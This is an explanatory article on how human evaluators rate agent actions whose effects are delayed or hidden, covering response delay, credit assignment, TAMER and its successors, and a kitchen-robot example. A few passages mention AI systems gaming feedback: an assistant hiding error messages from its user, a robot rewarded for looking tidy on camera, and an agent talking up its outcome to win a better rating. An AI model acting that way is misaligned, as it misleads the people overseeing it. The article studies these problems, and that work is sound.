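# Human feedback on agent actions with delayed or hidden consequences

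## What is a person judging when they rate an agent's action?

An artificial agent is a program or machine that carries out a task in steps, such as a robot that clears a table, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that searches websites and runs commands on a computer. People often train and supervise agents by rating what they do. An evaluator (called a "trainer" or "teacher" in older papers) watches the agent, or reads a record of its work, and signals approval or disapproval with a button, a slider or a score. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets better ratings. This works only if the algorithm connects each rating with the right behaviour and the evaluator knows enough about that behaviour to rate it. Both become difficult when the agent stands still between steps, when an action takes effect only later, or when the evaluator never sees the effect.

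### Agents, rewards and ratings

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. The state is the situation the agent faces, here the temperature of the room. The action is what the agent does: it switches the heater on or off. The reward is a number that tracks success, 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". It starts out close to random, and over many trials the algorithm shifts it towards actions that bring in more reward. The quantity to maximise is a sum over time,

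r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A formula computes the thermostat's reward at every step, so nobody has to foresee an action's consequences. If the heater stays on too long, the reward is zero once the room is too hot.

Many tasks have no such formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a household robot, for which it is unclear what to reward and by how much. A person can supply the missing signal through evaluative feedback, which indicates how good a behaviour was but not what to do instead. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, separate it from corrective feedback, in which the person edits or fixes the agent's work. Evaluative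 feedback requires less of people. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the evaluator has to judge the agent's behaviour accurately but need not be an expert at performing the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the evaluator to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete but can still tell a good performance from a bad one. However, a coach sees the result of the athlete's action, while a person rating an agent may not see the result of the agent's.

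In early systems the algorithm learned directly from each button press. This is a lot of work for the person, the learner has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to give consistent numerical ratings, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. Later systems therefore tend to use a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how a person would rate new behaviour and then takes the person's place during training. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model to it, and optimising the policy so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

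Most people know RLHF from chatbots, where the evaluator reads a finished response and rates all of it. Lambert notes that in the standard setup, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, and the response does not determine which prompt comes next. An agent that acts in steps is like the thermostat, since each action changes the situation for the next one. A step is one action together with the time until the agent's next action. Someone then has to choose whether the evaluator rates the whole run or single steps. Rating the whole run gives the evaluator context but doesn't show which action earned the rating. Ratings of single steps are easier to learn from but tedious to give.

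### Four moments in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot has to bake a lasagne, and an evaluator sits in the kitchen with a remote control with two buttons, "good" and "bad". At 18:00 the robot puts the dish in the oven and turns the dial to 250°C, although the recipe calls for 180°C. The robot stands still for two minutes and then leaves to vacuum the hall. By 18:30 the top of the lasagne has burnt. The evaluator opens the oven at 18:45.

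Rating an action involves four separate moments: the action (the turn of the dial), its consequence (the burnt top), the evaluator seeing that consequence, and the rating. If the robot had dropped the dish in front of her, all four would have happened within about a second, and a rating of "bad" would have been easy to give and interpret. With the oven, they are spread over 45 minutes, and she can give the rating at almost any point in that time.

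Even when an evaluator reacts to something she has just seen, her signal arrives after the action. This lag is called the response delay. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) puts the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Suppose the evaluator presses "good" because she likes how carefully the robot closed the oven door. By the time her signal arrives, the robot has moved on to the dial and is making a mistake, so the praise for the door arrives during the mistake. The problem is worse for faster agents. The robot in that paper made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make between 6 and 24 more decisions before the signal arrived. Engineers can't simply subtract a fixed delay, because it varies with things like the person's concentration and the complexity of the situation, as *DQN-TAMER* (2018) notes. Working out which earlier action or actions a signal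 or result belongs to is called credit assignment. Some formulas spread a rating over several recent actions according to how likely each is to be its target.

People also give feedback early, when they see what is about to happen. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a person who gives negative feedback just before the agent runs into an obstacle. The evaluator in the kitchen might press "bad" as the robot turns the dial past 180, before the dial stops. An algorithm that only assigns feedback to earlier actions could well attribute that "bad" to what the robot did with the door.

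During the two minutes of standing still, the robot may be waiting on purpose, computing its next movement, or stuck after a software crash, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the kitchen table. If she presses "bad" at 18:01, she may be rating the dial setting from a minute ago, or she may equally mean that the robot should get on with something. Knowing her exact reaction time would not settle which she means, because she may be rating the waiting itself.

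Silence is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe one system that treats the absence of a signal as a neutral zero, but they also point out that instructions to evaluators can turn silence into approval or disapproval. Two minutes without a button press could then count as sustained praise, sustained blame, or nothing, depending on a convention that the evaluator may have forgotten by the time the robot stops moving.

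The burnt top of the lasagne is a delayed consequence, an effect that appears only after later steps or after the rating. An evaluator who presses a button at 18:02 has seen the robot handle a hot oven neatly, but she can only predict how dinner will turn out, and she may not even try. Kaufmann and colleagues report a worry among researchers that evaluators drift towards rating short-term actions that are easy to judge and leave their longer-term preferences unexpressed. In this example, she would rate the robot "good" for its neat handling without judging the temperature it chose.

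Waiting until 18:45 removes the need to predict, but it brings back credit assignment on a much larger scale. The evaluator now knows that dinner is burnt, but not whether the cause was the dial, the choice of shelf, the thin layer of cheese, or the decision to leave the room. Psychologists study the same problem in human decisions. *Credit Assignment* (2023) calls it temporal credit assignment when someone makes a sequence of decisions and learns the outcome only at the end, and uses "feedback delay" for the time between a decision and seeing its outcome. The term can confuse readers who move between the two fields, because the feedback delay in this sense is 45 minutes in the kitchen, while the response delay, the time the evaluator takes to react, is still under a second.

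If the evaluator isn't in the kitchen and instead rates a video clip that ends when the robot walks out, the burnt top is a hidden consequence for her, an effect she can't see with the information she has. Waiting doesn't help, because the clip will never show the burnt top. The same consequence can therefore be delayed for one evaluator and hidden for another, depending on what the evaluation setup lets each of them see.

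Casper and colleagues explain that this is a problem for the reward model as well as for the person, because what the evaluator saw no longer determines how desirable the run was. If the camera angle cuts off the dial, a run at 180°C and a run at 250°C produce the same clip. The evaluator's score for the clip applies to both runs, so no number of further ratings of such clips will teach a reward model to tell them apart. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a software example, in which an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. The paper models the user as someone who rates what they believe happened. Sometimes all the information is available but the evaluator has no time to read it. A language-model agent may leave a trace, the record of its steps, that runs to thousands of lines, and an evaluator who reads only the last twenty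 is not much better off than one who has only the clip.

### Wrong judgement and misread judgement

Suppose the training data contain the entry "dial to 250°C: good". There are two quite different ways in which it could have got there.

The evaluator may have judged wrongly, either because she thought lasagne needs 250°C or because she couldn't see the dial and assumed the robot had set it properly. If she couldn't see the dial, her rating may have been the most sensible one available to her, but it is still wrong about the dinner. Alternatively, she may have judged correctly and the learner misinterpreted her rating. She meant to praise how the robot handled the door, but she pressed the button half a second late, and the algorithm attributed her praise to the dial setting.

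The entry alone doesn't distinguish these errors, and they need different remedies. A better estimate of her reaction time would assign her praise for the door to the right action. But if she believed 250°C was the right temperature, that estimate would only attach her mistaken judgment to the dial more precisely. Showing her the burnt lasagne could correct her belief about the temperature, but it wouldn't reassign a correct press that went to the wrong action. It can also lead to new feedback being assigned to the wrong action. When she looks into the oven at 18:45 and presses "bad", her verdict is accurate, but an algorithm that looks back less than a second punishes the robot for vacuuming the hall.

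An algorithm can attach a rating to the right action and still treat it as the wrong kind of quantity. Zhang and colleagues call correct interpretation one of the main challenges of learning from evaluative feedback, and they sort existing methods into two groups. Some treat the signal as a reward, which rates only the current decision, while others treat it as something closer to a value, which also reflects what will probably follow. Suppose an evaluator presses "good" as a dish goes into the oven because she expects a good dinner. Her rating already includes the expected dinner, so an algorithm that treats it as a plain reward and later adds her praise for the meal counts the dinner twice.

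MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a human signal is better understood as a comment on behaviour, roughly "that was good" or "that was bad", than as a reward to collect. Treating it as a reward can lead an agent to repeat actions in a loop. If a robot earns one point each time it puts a lasagne in the oven, it earns one point if it leaves the lasagne to bake and eleven if it takes it out and puts it back ten times, even though the evaluator never approved of the loop. Her comments may also be relative to what the agent usually does. If the robot has spent the past week putting dishes into a cold oven, she might well press "good" when it sets the oven to 250°C, because that is an improvement. A month later, she might press "bad" for the same setting. A learner that treats the earlier "good" as a permanent judgment of 250°C has misread it, although the evaluator meant it at the time.

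*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends, as a long-term aim, that the algorithm learn each person's way of giving feedback as it goes along. The paper also describes a bootstrapping problem that makes this difficult, since an algorithm that does not yet know how to interpret feedback has to learn how from more feedback.

A misread judgement pushes the agent towards behaviour that no evaluator endorsed, like the loop with the oven door, and someone who watches will often notice. Wrong judgements are harder to catch because they push the agent towards behaviour that evaluators do endorse. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model learns what humans approve of rather than what is good, and that training can exploit the difference. For example, a robot that learns from clips is rewarded for looking tidy on camera, even if it gets the temperature wrong.

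### Ratings before and after the result

An evaluator gives a foresight rating before knowing the result, so the rating depends on a prediction, as with the press at 18:02. An evaluator gives a hindsight rating after seeing a result, which may be real, like the burnt lasagne at 18:45, or a simulation of what would probably have happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), the source of this contrast, points out that the agent's own output can influence the prediction behind a foresight rating. For example, a robot that announces "dinner will be perfect" may get a better rating at 18:02 without any change to the dinner.

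A practice phase is a period in which evaluators learn the task and the controls before their feedback counts. In the kitchen, they could rate a few trial dinners and learn how baking at 250°C affects cheese. Staged evaluation means collecting separate judgements at different points, such as before and after the result is known, or on the plan, the individual steps and the result. Zou and colleagues similarly divide human feedback into feedback before, during and after a task. For the lasagne, the evaluator would see "bake at 250°C for 40 minutes" before the oven was turned on, rate the robot's handling of the dish as it happened, and rate the dinner once it was served.

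## How does a learner work out which action a rating was about?

When the evaluator in the kitchen presses "good", the learning algorithm receives only a number and its arrival time, which don't identify whether the rating was about the oven door, the dial or the vacuum cleaner. The classic method for working this out is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone tested on two computer games in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Much later work starts from TAMER's treatment of human signals, and some still uses its assumptions about timing.

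### Predicting the evaluator

A TAMER agent learns a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts what signal the evaluator would give for action a in state s. At every step the agent takes the available action with the highest predicted signal. If a signal then arrives, the algorithm subtracts the predicted signal from the real one and adjusts the model by a fraction of the error. If no signal arrives, it leaves the model unchanged, because the evaluator may not be paying attention, or may be satisfied and have stopped giving signals.

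Suppose the robot's model predicts a rating of 0.5 for turning the dial to 250°C and 0.3 for 180°C, and each update corrects a tenth of the error. The robot picks 250°C and the evaluator presses "bad", which counts as −1. The error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the prediction drops by 0.15 to 0.35. That is still above the 0.3 for 180°C, so the robot makes the same mistake at the next dinner. A second "bad" lowers the prediction to about 0.22, and from then on the robot picks 180°C.

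At that point the model is still far from predicting −1 for 250°C, but this doesn't matter because the robot's choice depends only on which prediction is higher. The example also shows why Knox and Stone didn't need random exploration in their experiments. Disapproval eventually pushes the agent to try something else. They acknowledge that this fails when the evaluator doesn't know about a good action, or doesn't know how good it is.

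### Why TAMER does not add up future signals

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the evaluator's signals as rewards and looks for the action that leads to the largest discounted sum of them. TAMER instead picks the action with the highest predicted immediate signal, even if another action would lead to more praise later.

Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive person can think about an action's long-term effects before she presses the button. Her signal is then a label on recent behaviour, and learning to predict it is a standard supervised learning problem. The learner only has to find the right action within a short window before the press. A thermostat's reward, by contrast, describes the temperature at one moment, so the algorithm has to trace it back through the whole history of the task to find which actions led to it.

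According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. The paper classifies TAMER as "reward replacement" because predicted human approval replaces the task's own reward.

The argument depends on the evaluator foreseeing the long-term effects. If she presses "good" at 18:02 because the robot handled the dish neatly, TAMER learns that 250°C is a good setting, and nothing that happens at 18:45 changes this unless she presses again. Knox and Stone say that TAMER might need changes for tasks in which behaviour is sometimes hidden or results arrive late.

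### Dividing one press among several steps

If the agent acts slowly enough, the algorithm can attach each signal to the latest action. Knox and Stone judged that several seconds between steps is enough for this and that several steps per second is too fast. For fast agents they treat the response delay as random and describe it with a probability density f(x), where x is the number of seconds between the behaviour and the press. The credit of a step is the probability that the press was about that step, which is the area under the density over the time the step took up:

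credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = the step's end to x = the step's start,

with both times counted backwards from the press. For the newest step, the lower limit is 0. The credits of all steps add up to 1.

The paper illustrates this with a gamma(2.0, 0.28) density, a lopsided hump that peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56. The area under it between 0 and x is

F(x) = 1 − (1 + x/0.28) · e^(−x/0.28),

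so the credit of a step is F(start) − F(end). Suppose every step lasts half a second and the press arrives just as the newest step ends. The newest step gets F(0.5) − F(0) = 0.53, and the one before it gets F(1.0) − F(0.5) = 0.34.

There is a problem with using this curve as it stands. About 16% of its area lies below 0.2 seconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds that fast, so the densities they used in practice are zero there. Moving the whole curve 0.2 seconds later fixes this and changes the result considerably:

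| Step | Time before the press | Credit, original curve | Credit, curve moved by 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.5 s | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Second newest | 0.5 to 1.0 s | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Third newest | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All older steps | more than 1.5 s | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Suppose the robot closes the oven door in one step and turns the dial in the next, and the evaluator's praise for closing the door arrives as the dial stops. With the original curve, the learner assigns most of the praise to turning the dial. With the moved curve, it assigns the largest share to closing the door, but still assigns 29% to turning the dial.

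The algorithm can correct misassigned credit over time. It multiplies the features of each recent step by that step's credit, adds the results, predicts one feedback signal for the sum, and spreads the correction across the steps in the same proportions. If the robot sometimes closes the door and then does something other than turn the dial, closing the door will continue to be credited with praise and turning the dial won't. If closing the door always comes just before turning the dial, the ratings aren't enough to fully separate the two actions.

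When steps last two seconds and the press comes as a step ends, either curve gives that step about 99% of the credit. If the press comes 0.3 seconds into a new step, the moved curve gives the new step only 5% and the previous one 94%. Always choosing the latest action would assign that press to the wrong step.

The formula also assumes that each press is about a single step. Knox and Stone admit that this will sometimes be false, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps anyway. The 0.2-second minimum is based on a 1984 study by Hockley of response times in visual search tasks. Judging whether a robot is doing well could easily take longer.

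### Tetris and Mountain Car

In the Tetris experiment, nine people trained agents to play the game. The agents placed less than one piece per second, so the algorithm applied each feedback signal to a single placement. After two practice runs, the trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone tried reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

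Knox and Stone tested the credit formula on Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. This makes some good moves look bad. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone spread the credit for each rating evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a rating came at the end of a step, that step got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

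Nineteen people trained the car for three runs of 20 episodes, with the first run counted as practice. On average, their agents did better than a reinforcement learner tuned for quick results. They also did better than one tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, then performed about the same. The agents trained by the five worst evaluators finished somewhat worse than this second learner. These results show that ordinary people can train a fast agent with the credit formula, but neither experiment ran the same agent without the formula, so we can't tell how much it helped.

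### What happens when a learner ignores the delay

*DQN-TAMER*, published in 2018, reports a more direct test in which a computer program is the evaluator. An agent has to find a goal five squares away in an 8-by-8 maze. The program sends +1 when a move brings the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. With the delay switched on, the signal arrives in the same step with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. The learners that allow for delay aren't given these probabilities and assume one third for each delay.

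The program also sends each signal only with a certain probability, because people often fail to react. In some tests, it imitates a person quitting by sending no more signals after 30 episodes.

The learner that ignores delay is a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns from the task's own rewards. It adds each human signal to the reward when the signal arrives. Without delay, it beats a DQN that gets no human signals, but with delay it does only about as well. The paper's introduction says that ignoring delay can make the effect of feedback "negative", but the maze results, as the paper describes them, show only a lost benefit.

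The proposed method, also called DQN-TAMER, learns two separate models, Q for the task's reward and H for the human signal. It takes the action with the highest value of

α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a),

where the weight α_h on the human model shrinks by 0.01% at every step, to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. When the simulated evaluator left, an agent that relied only on human signals stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER went on learning from the task's reward. It was also the most robust method when signals were rare. That safety net exists only where the task has a usable reward of its own, which is exactly what the kitchen robot lacks.

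A real person gave feedback only in a demonstration, in which a small robot car learned to get through a maze from the person's facial expressions. The car learned even though the software that read the expressions confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time. In the simulations, the evaluator sometimes gave feedback late but never early, whereas real people often give it early.

### Signals about the next action

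Researchers had seen this before TAMER existed. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send a positive or negative message at any time and click on an object to make the message about it. The instructions explicitly described these messages as feedback.

If people had used object messages only as feedback, the messages should have been about the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the participants, fewer than half were. The researchers also looked at cases where Sophie stood in front of the shelf and someone rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray still on it. There was no reason to praise an empty bowl on a shelf, so they read such a reward as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such rewards, and in interviews many said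 that they had tried to point Sophie to the next object.

A formula that assigns ratings only to past actions will assign such a signal to the wrong one, as with the early "bad" at the oven dial. If Sophie has just put the spoon in the wrong place when a participant rewards the bowl, the algorithm rewards her for misplacing the spoon and gives no credit to the action the participant wanted.

Extending the density to negative delays would give some credit to steps after the press. But the algorithm would then have to wait before it could learn from a signal, and some of the praise for the last action would be credited to the next one. Thomaz and colleagues instead planned to use one mouse button for feedback and another for guidance in the next version of their game. The person's choice of button would show which kind of message she was sending, so the algorithm wouldn't have to infer it from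 the timing.

On average, 69.8% of their participants' messages were positive, and this bias towards praise was present even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie behaved well. This is a further reason not to add up human signals as rewards, because an agent that maximises the sum of mostly positive signals can gain by prolonging the task.

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) report more recent evidence of early signals. They recorded one person saying only "yes" and "no" during 30 minutes of Atari games. They noticed that the person sometimes commented on what had just happened and sometimes on what was about to happen, so they matched each word with the events from half a second before it to half a second after it. However, this person was playing the games as a demonstration for the agent, and a player knows a character's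 next move better than an evaluator does.

### What has replaced the delay curve

No single method has replaced the fixed delay curve, but some systems have simplified it to a single constant delay. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The algorithm shifted all the ratings earlier in time, by two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. The researchers chose these values in preliminary trials on themselves.

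Two seconds is much longer than most of the delays TAMER assumed. Under the gamma curve in the table, even with its 0.2-second shift, only about 1% of signals would come that late. In the bowling game, people may have been waiting to see where the ball went, in which case the constant includes some of that wait as well as reaction time.

In the maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same reinforcement learner without human feedback, and up to 50 percent higher than an updated version of Deep TAMER, which is TAMER with a neural network. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the constant shift helped, because GUIDE also used richer ratings and combined them with the task's reward, while the Deep TAMER agent learned from human signals alone. One constant also may not suit everyone. In the hide-and-seek game, people with faster reflexes trained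 better agents, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a better match between those people's ratings and the agent's actions.

Knox and Stone had also suspected that evaluators raise their standards as the agent improves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) addressed this problem using the same recordings. It compared ratings only within five-second windows and turned them into statements such as "this moment was better than that one". With the 15 evaluators who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method trained better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one maze game until the researchers let models of the different evaluators vote. Such comparisons cancel out slow changes in an evaluator's standards, but they don't correct late ratings, because a rating attached to the wrong moment also produces a wrong comparison.

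Fixed windows are still in use. In Poole and Lee's *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), a person rated replays of other people's attempts at a navigation task, and the software assigned each signal to a 600-millisecond window. The paper cites TAMER for this step.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) depart most clearly from delay curves in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They study people who supervise a simulated car and take the controls when it drives badly. A takeover provides a demonstration of better driving as well as evaluative feedback, but it raises the same question of which earlier action was at fault. The delay can be much longer than a reaction time, because people in the experiments sometimes missed the mistake, or saw it and waited to find out whether the car would recover.

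An earlier method, expert intervention learning, treats the actions just before a takeover as bad. Zhu and colleagues found that blaming all of the 30 steps before a takeover worked poorly, presumably because many of those actions were fine. Their method asks the person afterwards how late the takeover was, on a scale from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed, or nobody could have prevented the crash). People are poor at estimating delays in seconds but usually know roughly how late they were.

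The algorithm then learns a cost for every action by comparing stretches of driving. If someone took over at level 3, the stretch before it should have a higher total cost than a stretch in which a person with the same or a lower tolerance for mistakes did not step in. With c for the learned cost, the model gives the probability that stretch A is worse than stretch B as

P(A worse than B) = e^(Σc over A) / (e^(Σc over A) + e^(Σc over B)).

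No single comparison shows which action in A was to blame. But if steady steering also appears in many stretches without a takeover, assigning it a high cost would make the model's predictions wrong there, so the model tends to learn high costs for actions that are common before takeovers and rare elsewhere. Comparisons alone were not enough, and the method did badly without a second source of training data, in which the researchers added random errors to expert actions and set the cost equal to the size of the error.

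On a simulated motorway with human supervisors, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs with the new method, 85% with a standard method that learns only from the takeovers, and 100% with expert intervention learning. The new method's advantage was smaller at a roundabout, where the rates were 24%, 36% and 30%, in the same order. At an intersection the new method again had the fewest crashes, but it completed the turn no more often than the standard method.

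Much of the benefit in the motorway test came from asking people how late they had taken over. When the researchers replaced those answers with the tolerance level they had asked people to aim for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. The test also used more than 2,200 takeovers, far more corrections than most people would be willing to give a household robot.

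## What happens to feedback when an agent slows down or pauses?

The delay formulas in TAMER and its successors work best when an agent acts at a steady pace, but many agents don't. A robot may spend half a second on one movement and then stand still for ten seconds. If each step takes longer, the evaluator has more time to judge it, and her signal is more likely to arrive before the next step begins. If the agent stops for no visible reason, as when the kitchen robot stood still for two minutes, she has to guess what the pause means, and the learning algorithm has to estimate what her feedback refers to.

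### How much time people need to judge a step

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about training agents from brain signals recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). For comparison, the researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge an agent's moves in a maze by pressing one key if a move was right and another if it was wrong. The agent made the right move 80% of the time.

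| Time between moves | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Comfort, from 1 to 7 | Workers who felt able to mark every move correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 56.6% | 41.5% | 5.4 | 40% |
| 1.0 s | 49.8% | 38.8% | 4.9 | 26% |
| 0.5 s | 34.9% | 14.1% | 3.9 | 14% |

The labelling figures are measured accuracy, while the last two columns are the workers' own reports. The averages include people who barely took part. Excluding workers who labelled fewer than half of the moves raises accuracy at 1.5 seconds to 74.1% for right moves and 53.4% for wrong ones. At 0.5 seconds, accuracy rises to 56.4% and 21.6%, but this also excludes 43% of the workers. Most workers said the ideal interval would be between 1.5 and 3 seconds, or longer. This is only their opinion, because the experiment did not test intervals above 1.5 seconds.

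Some of the errors at high speed may come from timing. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, the active workers took an average of 0.54 seconds to respond to a wrong move. If the agent moves every 0.5 seconds, a response that slow arrives during the next move. Yet Xu and colleagues report an average response time of only about 0.2 seconds for wrong moves at this speed. People are unlikely to spot mistakes more than twice as fast just because the game has sped up. More likely, many of these presses were late reactions to the previous move that the software counted as quick reactions to the next one. If so, part of the drop in accuracy comes from correct judgements that were recorded against the wrong move.

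### A virtual dog that slows down when it is uncertain

Running every agent slowly would give people time, but it would also lengthen training, and much of the extra time would go to steps that hardly need judging. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) tried slowing the agent down only where it was uncertain what to do. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a comprehension check used reward and punishment to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room".

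The dog's algorithm keeps a list of tasks that the person might have in mind and updates the probability of each one after every signal. For each possible action a, it adds up the probabilities of the tasks for which a is the best next action. This gives P(a), the probability that a is right. The algorithm measures uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ P(a) · ln P(a),

which is 0 when one action is certainly right and about 1.39 when all four directions are equally likely. It then sets the time per step, in seconds, to

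T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))).

If one direction has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.33 and the step takes 0.72 seconds. If the two are equally likely, H is 0.69 and the step takes 1.81 seconds. Uncertainty about the task doesn't always slow the dog down. In a long corridor, every task on the list may require the same direction, so the dog runs to the end and slows down where the routes divide.

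Each participant trained one dog with this adaptive speed and one with a constant speed, either 0.5 or 2.0 seconds per step. Peng and colleagues compared the dogs on four measures:

- **Accuracy**, the share of tasks that people taught successfully, did not differ significantly between the three speeds.
- **Time** until the dog first found a best policy was shorter with the adaptive dog than with the slow one. It did not differ significantly between the adaptive dog and the fast one, although the fast dog was quicker in two of the three environments.
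- **The number of actions** was lower for the adaptive dog than for the fast one, and similar to the number for the slow one.
- **Explicit feedback**, meaning actual rewards and punishments, was about the same in total for the adaptive and fast dogs. Since the adaptive dog took fewer actions, it received more feedback per action.

The adaptive dog looks like a good compromise, nearly as quick as the fast dog and with about as few actions as the slow one. Fewer actions would matter a lot for a physical robot, because each wrong action can break something. The paper's claim that the adaptive dog "dominates" the others is too strong, because it roughly tied with at least one of them on every measure.

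However, of the 86.7% of participants who had a preference, 73% preferred the constant-speed dog to the adaptive one because they found it easier to predict or control. Many of those who preferred the adaptive dog said that its changes of speed showed them how well it understood the task. People who had compared the adaptive dog with the fast dog chose it more often (36.7%) than people who had compared it with the slow dog (13.3%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

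### Did people respond to the extra time or to the harder decisions?

While training the adaptive dog, participants gave explicit feedback on a larger share of its slow steps than of its fast ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that an agent can adjust its speed to get more feedback where it needs it. One participant said that the slower movement was less stressful and gave them time to decide between reward and punishment.

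But the adaptive dog slows down when its algorithm rates several actions as plausible, such as at a fork. People have more to judge at a fork than in a corridor, and the dog is more likely to go the wrong way. They might therefore comment more at forks even if the dog always moved at the same speed.

A preliminary study in the same paper helps separate the two explanations. Another 60 workers trained dogs that moved at a constant 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 2.0 seconds per step, so slowness no longer coincided with uncertainty. The slower dogs still received more explicit feedback, and they took longer to train but needed fewer actions. This suggests that time itself matters, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison, so time's share of the effect in the main experiment is unknown. A dog that slowed down at random moments would be a better test.

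Peng and colleagues counted feedback signals without reporting how many were correct, so their results don't show whether feedback became more accurate. The maze experiment partly addresses this, since workers there labelled moves more accurately, as well as more often, when they had more time.

Evaluators may also infer something about an agent from a change in its speed. Participants who were told in the tutorial that the dog's speed depended on its confidence gave more explicit feedback than those who were not, although the dogs' accuracy, training time and number of actions were about the same. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence on whether people took slow movement as a sign of confidence or confusion.

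### What a pause can mean

A slow agent, such as a dog that takes two seconds per step, still gives its evaluator new actions to rate, but a paused agent does not. How she should respond to a pause depends on why the agent has stopped. If it is planning, she should wait to rate it until it acts. If it has finished, she can rate the whole task. If it is stuck, a "bad" rating may be fair, but it should apply to whatever got the agent stuck. If it is waiting for permission to continue, it needs an answer, which neither rating button provides. When a software agent is slow, she may have turned to other work and miss the end of the pause.

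People's reactions to the same pause also depend on how much they know about the task. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) had people guide agents through a Minecraft maze with the arrow keys. One version of the agent stood still for two seconds before following each instruction. Participants in an earlier experiment by Krening and Feigh, who could see the whole environment, had consistently rated this version worst. Srivastava and colleagues' participants, who could see only part of the maze, rated it about as highly as the versions that obeyed at once. When the maze also contained water that ended the attempt if the agent stepped into it, the delayed version caused the least frustration, even though it took much longer to train.

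The researchers think people used the two seconds to decide on the next move, and that they may even expect a more intelligent agent to hesitate. The extra time doesn't help someone who can already see the way out. But these participants gave instructions, and people who rate actions may react differently.

Even when a robot isn't pausing, its evaluator can be wrong about what it is doing. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still depending on the position of a nearby object. Knox trained it himself, using a remote with one button for approval and another for disapproval. Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because what he thought was happening didn't match the software's representation of it.

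One mismatch arose at the start of actions because Nexi's wheels needed time to accelerate after each change of action. The software could already be recording "turn right" while Nexi still appeared to stand still. If Knox praised it for standing still, the algorithm could credit the turn. The researchers set the steps at 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still, long enough for the trainer to see and rate each action.

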